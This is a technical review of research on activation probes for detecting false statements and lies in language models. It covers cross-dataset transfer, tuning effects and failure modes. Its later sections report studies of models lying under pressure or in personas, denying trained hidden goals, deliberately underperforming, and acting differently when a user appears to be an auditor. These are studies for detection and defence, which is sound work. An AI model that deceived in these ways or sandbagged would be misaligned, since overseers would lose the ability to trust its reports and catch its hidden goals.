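Adding training data from the same type of task doesn't always help. Adding XSum improved every method on CNN/DailyMail, but adding CNN/DailyMail made two of the three methods worse on XSum, and the finetuned model lost 20 points. The reason may be a cue that marks false summaries in CNN/DailyMail but is misleading in XSum, though the experiment didn't test for one.

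### Removing the question from the answer's activation

Another way to improve transfer is to change the probe's input. Yao and colleagues argue that much of the difference between datasets comes from their questions, which leave a trace in the activation at the end of the answer. They take the activation at the end of the question, h_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, h_A, and remove the part of h_A that points along h_Q:

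v = h_A − [(h_A·h_Q) / (h_Q·h_Q)] h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (1, 1) and h_A is (3, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2, so v is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1), which is perpendicular to h_Q. Unlike Ying and colleagues' erasure methods, this step uses no labels and removes a different direction for each question. The researchers then select the layers and coordinates that best separate right from wrong answers in the training data, and train a small neural network on them.

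The method transferred much better from the three general datasets to BioASQ.

| Model | Baseline, transfer to BioASQ | Question removed, transfer to BioASQ | Question removed, trained on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.800 |

Removing the question's direction from the answer activation accounts for only part of the improvement. In Qwen3-14B, a detector that used the same selected layers and coordinates but left the answer activation unchanged scored 0.66, so the selection accounted for about half of the rise from 0.55 to 0.77. In the larger Qwen model, it accounted for more than half. The choice of direction still matters, because removing a random direction instead gave no clear benefit in either model.

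The question's activation also contains useful information. A detector that used only this activation scored 0.71 and 0.73 on BioASQ in the two Qwen models, slightly better than one that used only the unchanged answer activation. It had no access to the answer, so it was probably detecting how hard the question was for the model, and some of that ability carried over to biology. Even so, when Yao and colleagues gave the detector the question's activation alongside v, scores rose by 2 to 8 points on familiar datasets and fell by 1 to 10 points on BioASQ.

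These results show that a detector can transfer fairly well on a model's own answers, so the earlier failures on biology don't prove that the information is missing. But the experiment left out only one dataset, BioASQ, which is still a test of factual knowledge. Azizian and colleagues also found poor transfer on mathematical reasoning, which Yao and colleagues leave to future work.

### Adding measures of the model's confidence

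A probe can also use features that mean roughly the same thing in every dataset. Ha and Vo combined the activations with a few measures of how confident the model was in its answer. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the model is undecided. For short answers, they computed the entropy and negative log probability at each token of the answer, then used the average and maximum of each.

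Joint training raised AUROC on new datasets in 32 of 36 comparisons. The gains were larger for short answers. In Llama2-7B, the AUROC of a probe trained on SQuAD rose from 0.669 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. All four drops were in the same model and involved SWAG, either as the test dataset or as training data.

The confidence measures could be responsible for most of the transfer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes applied to a new dataset added little to a simple measure of confidence. Ha and Vo compare activations alone with activations plus confidence, which doesn't show how well confidence would do by itself. A probe that combines the two is also likely to struggle on questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence, such as those in TruthfulQA.

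Ha and Vo's analysis of the random forests suggests why the added features sometimes fail to help. The confidence measures usually had the most influence on the predictions, but in Llama2-7B's forest for SWAG, some activation coordinates had more. Training determines each feature's influence from the training data alone, where dataset-specific features of the activations can predict better than confidence does. Ha and Vo expected the confidence measures to help most when they kept only the 300 most informative of the 4,096 activation coordinates, less when they kept all 4,096, and least when they used activations from five layers. The results followed that order in 24 of the 36 comparisons.

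## What instruction tuning, model size and prompt wording change

In the left-out tests of Cho and colleagues, joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models but did little for the three GPT-2 models. GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests and answer questions. One could conclude that joint training works only after instruction tuning.

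Cho and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because all their models with fewer than 1 billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned, so the difference could come from size instead. Size probably does matter, since they tested two sizes of tuned model from both the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2 families, and in each family the larger model scored higher after joint training.

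GPT-2 also differs from the other models in its factual knowledge. Even probes trained on SciQ score only 0.58 to 0.64 on it in the three GPT-2 models, and joint training can't recover information that a model lacks. The choice of layer may matter too. On TruthfulQA, the last layer was best for each GPT-2 model, while the tuned models did best between 46% and 75% of the way through their layers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, transfer between datasets fell more sharply in the late layers of base models than in those of chat models, so GPT-2's probes may have used a layer that transfers poorly.

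### A base model that beat two chat models

Liu and colleagues provide a counterexample. They ran their strict left-out test on the base version of Mistral-7B as well as on two LLaMA-2 chat models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Difference-of-means probe | Logistic regression probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 77.1 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 70.5 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
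| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 73.9 | 72.6 | 72.7 |

With difference of means, Mistral, the base model, beat both chat models on seven of the eight test datasets. Its lead over the 13B model shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.8 without XSum, a set of news summaries. With logistic regression, Mistral and the 13B model are about equal. Mistral's advantage is therefore modest, but joint training can produce a useful probe without instruction tuning.

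Tuning could still make a difference, since Mistral and LLaMA-2 had different pretraining and a tuned Mistral might have done even better. LLaMA-2-7B-chat is also the only model for which Liu and colleagues report the effect of training on TruthfulQA alone, so we don't know how much joint training added to the Mistral probe's score.

The last column suggests that tuning may improve a model's stated judgements more than it improves its probes. Mistral did poorly when asked whether an answer was correct, although a probe on its activations could often classify the answer correctly. The two chat models allow a cleaner comparison of size because they belong to the same family and are both tuned. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the accuracy of both probes by a little over three points and the accuracy of the model's stated judgements by almost eight.

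### The same model before and after tuning

Bao and colleagues tested probes on negated statements in both the base and tuned versions of four Llama models, which isolates the effect of tuning. Tuning changed the number of topics on which probes succeeded only in the 70-billion-parameter pair, and only by one. Going from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B added four topics, so size mattered more than tuning here, although a count of topics can miss smaller changes.

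Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B in more detail. They trained a difference-of-means probe on five of six sets of short factual statements and tested it on the sixth, which is a mild left-out test. They also applied the base model's probe, without retraining, to the tuned model's activations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

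| Left-out statements | Base model, own probe | Tuned model, own probe | Tuned model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

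The base model's probe worked as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe. In Mistral-7B, it did slightly better, averaging 89.0% against 87.2%. The base model's direction also steered the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own direction. When Du and colleagues used each direction to flip the tuned Llama's true-or-false labels, the effects were within 0.04 of each other on every dataset.

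Jointly trained probes also did well in the base models, averaging 89.5% in Llama and 86.3% in Mistral. Tuned Llama averaged about three points higher than base Llama, but only one point higher without the city statements. On those statements, the base model's probe was 81% accurate in the base model and 96% in the tuned one, so the probe's direction doesn't explain the difference. Tuning may have made true and false city statements easier to separate, or it may only have shifted their scores relative to the cutoff, which is fixed in the paper's probe.

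The same kind of comparison can detect changes caused by tuning. Du and colleagues also computed a direction for refusing requests. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Tuning changed truth directions for simple facts much less than it changed refusal directions.

Du and colleagues dropped a third version of Mistral, finetuned on example conversations, from the probe experiments because it performed no better than chance on these datasets. This is the main gap in the evidence, since some kinds of tuning may do damage that the published averages don't include.

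Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 base and chat models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Ordinary true-or-false probes transferred poorly from one topic to another. But the main results average over all 16 models, so they don't show whether probes did better on the chat models. They are also hard to compare with Du and colleagues' results, because a probe had to recognise statements about invented places, drugs and words as neither true nor false.

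### Why tuning can spare facts but move sycophantic answers

Tuning has a much clearer effect on how well probes work on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of three Llama models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested them on sycophantic answers. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The probe directions for the training statements and the sycophantic answers were also less alike in the chat models.

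We can turn these scores into distances using the formula from the two-coordinate example, which assumes equal, normally distributed noise. If the average honest and sycophantic answers are d standard deviations apart along the fact probe's direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

A score of 0.74 corresponds to a d of about 0.91, and a score of 0.62 to about 0.43. On this reading, tuning roughly halved the separation along the fact direction in the 70B model. A probe trained on sycophantic answers still detects them almost perfectly in the chat version, so the two kinds of answer still differ, but mostly along other directions.

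This is consistent with the finding that probes for simple facts still work after tuning. Whether a fact probe works on sycophantic answers depends both on the direction it learned from facts and on how the activations for honest and sycophantic answers differ. Tuning can change how those activations differ without changing the direction, and may well do so, because it trains a model in how to respond to people and little of that training concerns simple facts such as which country a city is in. Mistral's good results are also consistent with this explanation, because none of its test tasks involved a user pressing for a wrong answer.

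The sycophancy result is less secure for other models. In two Qwen2.5 pairs, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Part of the gap could also come from the test items, which differed between the base and chat probes if each version supplied its own answers. The chat version of Llama 70B gave in on 8.5% of questions, and more often when its first answer was wrong or unsure. Tuning could change which questions a model gives in on. Giving both versions the same transcripts would remove this problem.

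Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They show that the two occur together, but they didn't test whether altering the geometry makes a model less sycophantic.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Adding a question to the prompt can change what a probe finds, even when the model stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a statement on its own, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. In both cases, the probe used the activation at the last token.

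For simple facts, the directions from bare statements and from prompts with a question were nearly perpendicular, but transfer from the bare statements to the prompts with a question dropped sharply only at some layers. The drop was larger and more consistent on statements that required counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. Directions from different questions, such as whether the statement was true or false and whether the model could evaluate it, were very similar.

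The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.00 with it. Probes trained on two-operation sums gained more, transferring weakly without the question but averaging 0.96 with it.

The two prompts differ in length, last token and use of the word "Answer", as well as in the question, so the researchers tested several variations.

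| Prompt | Direction, compared with the bare statement's | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question, statement, "Answer:" | nearly perpendicular for simple facts | better from arithmetic to facts |
| Question, statement, "Answer." | almost the same change as with a colon | not reported |
| Question, statement | very similar to the bare statement's | not reported |
| "Green table running bright", statement, "Answer:" | different, but less so | much like the bare statement |
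| "Read the following sentence", statement, "Answer:" | different, but less so | much like the bare statement |

The better transfer seems to require both a question about correctness and the word "Answer". The question had little effect on the direction without "Answer", and adding "Answer" without such a question didn't improve transfer. A transfer test with the question alone would make this more certain. Extra words before the statement don't explain the improvement, and neither does the last token, because replacing the colon with a full stop changed almost nothing.

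A likely explanation is that the two together put the probe at the point where the model is about to output a verdict. After a bare sentence, the model only has to predict how the text continues. After "Answer:", it has to predict something like "yes" or "no", and that prediction could look much the same for a statement about a sum as for one about a city. This would explain both the new direction and the better transfer. It would also make the probe less useful, because a probe that detects the coming verdict adds little to asking the model and could fail when the verdict is false. This explanation is still a guess, because the researchers didn't compare their probes with the model's answers.

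The improvement was also limited. Probes trained on simple facts still did poorly on counting, whatever the prompt. In two Gemma models, the question improved transfer to simple facts mainly for probes trained on counting, not for those trained on arithmetic. All four models were instruction-tuned, since such models are more likely to follow the instruction. The same question might help less in a base model, but worked examples could help there. When Du and colleagues gave their base Llama four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE before the one it had to judge, steering shifted its labels nearly as strongly as in the tuned version.

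Because wording has these effects, studies of tuning are harder to compare when they use different prompts. Ying and colleagues present most statements as a chatbot's reply to a request for a fact, while Cho and colleagues pair questions with answers. Du and colleagues write in their main text that they computed the truth direction from prompts with four worked examples, but in their appendix that they used bare statements. If the appendix is right, their finding that tuning preserves the direction applies to bare statements, and the direction that appears when a model has to judge a statement could behave differently.

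### How to separate tuning from size

A test that separates the effects of instruction tuning and model size would compare base and tuned versions of the same models at several sizes, using the same held-out datasets throughout. The Qwen2.5 family would suit this because both versions are available from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It includes tuned models below 1 billion parameters and base models above it, the two combinations missing from the experiment by Cho and colleagues.

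For each model, researchers would train one probe on a single dataset and another on several, then score both on a dataset left out of training. Write S for the score of the first and J for the score of the second. At each size, the effect of tuning on the benefit of joint training is

(J − S in the tuned model) − (J − S in the base model)

If joint training works only after instruction tuning, J − S should stay near zero in base models of every size. If size matters instead, J − S should grow with size in both base and tuned models, with little difference between the two. A third probe, trained on the left-out dataset, would show whether the model contains any information about correctness. Without that probe, a small model that lacks this information could be mistaken for one whose truth directions don't generalise.

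The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model should read the same supplied answers, so that tuning can't change the test items. Researchers should choose the probe's layer separately for each version, using only the training datasets, and run the test with and without a question in the prompt about whether the answer is correct. Applying each version's probe to the other's activations would show whether tuning changed the probe's direction or just made true and false answers easier to separate along the same direction.

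A smaller experiment could settle the narrower claim that joint training helps only instruction-tuned models. Base versions of the five tuned models that gained from joint training are publicly available, so researchers could repeat Cho and colleagues' test on these base models.

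## Where broadly trained probes still fail

Training on several datasets stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue only if the cue fails to predict truth in at least one of them. A new dataset can differ from the training data because its statements take more steps to check, or because it contains lies, where the model gives a false answer even though it has a true one. Probes trained on factual statements often fail on both kinds of dataset, although those trained on the largest collection so far work on several new kinds of lying.

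### Harder statements about the same facts

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used the same facts about cities to build statements of increasing difficulty. The easiest statements name a city and its country. Harder ones require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and the hardest of these list five or six cities. If a probe does worse on the longer lists, it is therefore unlikely to be because the model doesn't know the facts.

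In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-city lists was nearly perfect on other two-city lists but scored only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on them. The two-city probe may never have learned to detect a correct count, because a model can judge two-city statements by checking each city separately. When the researchers trained a new probe for each list length from three to five cities, the score dropped at three and then barely changed. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than the number of cities.

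Arithmetic probes also got worse as the equations got longer. A probe trained on one-operation sums did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations still scored below 0.65 on those with three.

A low transfer score can have two causes, which need different remedies. For five-city lists, the activations contain information about correctness, but mostly along a direction that the two-city probe doesn't use. By the formula from the two-coordinate example, a fall from 0.82 to 0.57 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.2 between the two probes, so adding five-city lists to the training data should help.

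With three-operation equations, the activations may contain little that a linear probe can read. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59. If the signal is missing, more varied training data won't help. The model may not have worked out the answer, or it may encode the result at another token or in a way that a linear probe can't read. The researchers didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. The probe may also have scored low because 700 training equations were too few.

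Harder statements are also longer in these datasets, so length could account for part of the drop. To test this, one could keep the five cities but ask only about the first, so that the statement stays long but requires no counting.

Each of these probes was trained on a single task, so the experiment doesn't show how a probe trained on several tasks would do on statements harder than any in its training data. The closest evidence comes from Azizian and colleagues, whose six-task probes did poorly on multi-step mathematics problems when those were left out of training.

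### Giving in to an expert

In the sycophancy set of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a lie is a multiple-choice answer that the model switches to in order to agree with a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor. In the matching honest item, the same expert favours the model's first answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

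Probes trained on facts scored about 0.55 on this set, and much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In those items, every lie is also a wrong answer, so the probes were failing to recognise wrong answers too. The restriction matters because the labels describe honesty, not truth. If the model's first answer was wrong, giving in to the expert could make its answer right, and a probe that detects correct answers would then seem to miss a lie.

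The format may cause part of the failure. The model replies with only an option letter, while the fact probes were trained on full statements. Testing those probes on right and wrong letters with no expert present would show how much of the failure comes from the format rather than the pressure.

The model's estimate of the correct answer may also have changed. A professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, so a model that follows it isn't necessarily lying. The scores were also similar for items where the model was confident in its answer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

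A probe trained on all the datasets, including this one, did detect these lies. The comparison of base and chat models suggests that instruction tuning makes them harder for fact probes to detect.

### True statements that count as lies

In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt calls for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement counts as a lie, which makes truth and honesty exact opposites.

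A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 on this set, and a perfect detector of broken expectations would score 1. The fact probes scored about 0.55 under this prompt, so they did not reliably detect either.

The reversed score of 0.28 came from the opposite test, in which a probe was trained on this set and tested on ordinary statements. The probe had been trained to score false statements higher than true ones, so if it had learned only literal truth, it would have scored close to 0 on ordinary statements. Flipping its sign would raise its score to 0.72, so it had learned something about truth, and the reversal came largely from the labels.

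### When honest text can't identify the probe

A probe trained only on honest text, such as the conversations with allies in the secret-value game, has a similar problem, because the true answer always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more such conversations can't show whether the probe has learned to track the true answer or the answer the model is supposed to give.

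With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the secret value, so a probe's AUROCs against the two labels must add up to 1. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for detecting the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting the expected answer.

Jayabahu rewarded three copies of Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until they did so every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show that a model has lost or hidden the truth. The probes trained on both kinds also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

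Good scores on honest conversations don't show whether a probe will fail this way. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ally conversations with different instructions. Both scored perfectly on unseen ally conversations, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

### Role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on false beliefs that a model adopts as part of a role. They gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They set each persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. The models answered 1,486 questions, once in the persona and once as a normal assistant. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model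 says as a normal assistant, even if it fits the persona.

In the first test, each reply keeps the prompt that produced it, so every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true reply follows the normal prompt. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the persona prompt. The second test removes this shortcut by placing both replies after the persona prompt.

A third test checks whether probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions instead of whether it is true. For example, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. The table gives AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B for six of the older probes and a new one.

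| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts as a chatbot's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
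| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts plus demands for wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the older probes do well in the first test, but two fall below chance when both replies share a prompt. All six reverse on the obedience test, which suggests they partly detect whether a reply follows instructions.

The new probe's training data includes questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so the correct reply disobeys the prompt. This addition mattered more than the amount of data, because a larger dataset doesn't remove a cue that matches the label in every example. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had 129,776 training examples, the most of any older probe, and still scored 0.032 on the obedience test.

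The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove that cue. Its score on the personas is better evidence, but it was weaker on some fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 on the wizard in Gemma 3 27B with the shared prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and two similar tests, but 0.171 on the personas with the shared prompt, so some other, unidentified cue must be causing its errors on the personas.

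These labels also conflict with those of the expectation-inverted set. When a prompt asks for a role that calls for falsehoods, von Klinski and colleagues count a true statement as honest, while Ying and colleagues count it as a lie. A probe that detects only literal truth would match the first labels and give the opposite of the second. Anyone choosing a probe has to decide which definition of a lie it should follow.

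### Transfer between kinds of deception

A probe trained on one kind of deception may not detect other kinds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe trained to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, with the same factual statements after both. In Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was prompted to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew.

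They then trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts accounted for only 2.5%. Adding more factual topics may therefore do little to help a deception probe of this kind generalize.

Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues used the test scores to choose them, so this is an upper bound, and a user should expect a lower score. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the low transfer scores don't mean the information was missing.

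An informal experiment posted on an online forum found worse transfer in five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three datasets, in which a model plays a deceptive role, conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a test. Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, but the average on other datasets was 0.468. The strongest reversals, with scores from 0.157 to 0.273, came from training on role-play and testing on deliberate underperformance. Without those five results, the average would be about 0.52, still close to chance.

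This experiment is weaker evidence than the others. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing lies they had not generated. The formats also differed, with free text in the role-play and multiple-choice answers in the underperformance test. Probes for the underperformance test were almost perfect even in the smallest model, which suggests that the probes may have relied on a surface cue.

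Transfer can be much better when the situations are more alike. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously, because a scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on the instructed ones, and the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. But a classifier trained on instructed data to distinguish honest replies, fabrications and omissions correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The study covers one model, and another language model judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive.

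### Lies that a model learned in training

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to lie without any instruction in the prompt. To show that such a model is lying, researchers need evidence that it believes the opposite of what it says, since fine-tuning may instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat a phrase. Cooney found little evidence of contradictory beliefs in seven families of models that earlier studies had used to study lying. Probes may therefore score low on those models because the labels are wrong.

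Cooney trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that they deny in their answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models' lies.

The best evidence that broader data helps comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Nearly all the lies contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so a model that denies a hidden goal is a new kind of case for the probes. To score a reply, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's output after the answers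 "Yes" and "No".

One test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney's study, that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish each model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. On politically sensitive falsehoods from Chinese models, the probes scored at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. That test was easier because it left out replies that a judge found only partly false.

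These results are much better than Cooney's, but balanced accuracy depends on a cutoff, so a shift in the scores could explain some of the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning was not part of the probes' input. The probes did about as well as simply asking the model. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe.

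Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model trained to fail at mathematics may not have believed it had that goal when asked. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the probe would still have given a user little warning without the example.

Another model steered business customers towards a particular company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably have missed the hidden goal.

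Even the probe with the 94% result would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, the probe would flag about 21 of every 1,000 answers, and only about one of those 21 would be a lie.

Training a probe on many kinds of untruth makes it more likely to work on a new kind, but doesn't show which new kinds it will miss. Probes trained on the same data scored from 0.63 to 0.997 on models that were all denying a hidden goal, and measuring that spread required labelled denials from each model. No such labels exist for a kind of lie that nobody has sampled, so a high average score on other kinds doesn't justify treating a low probe output as evidence of honesty.
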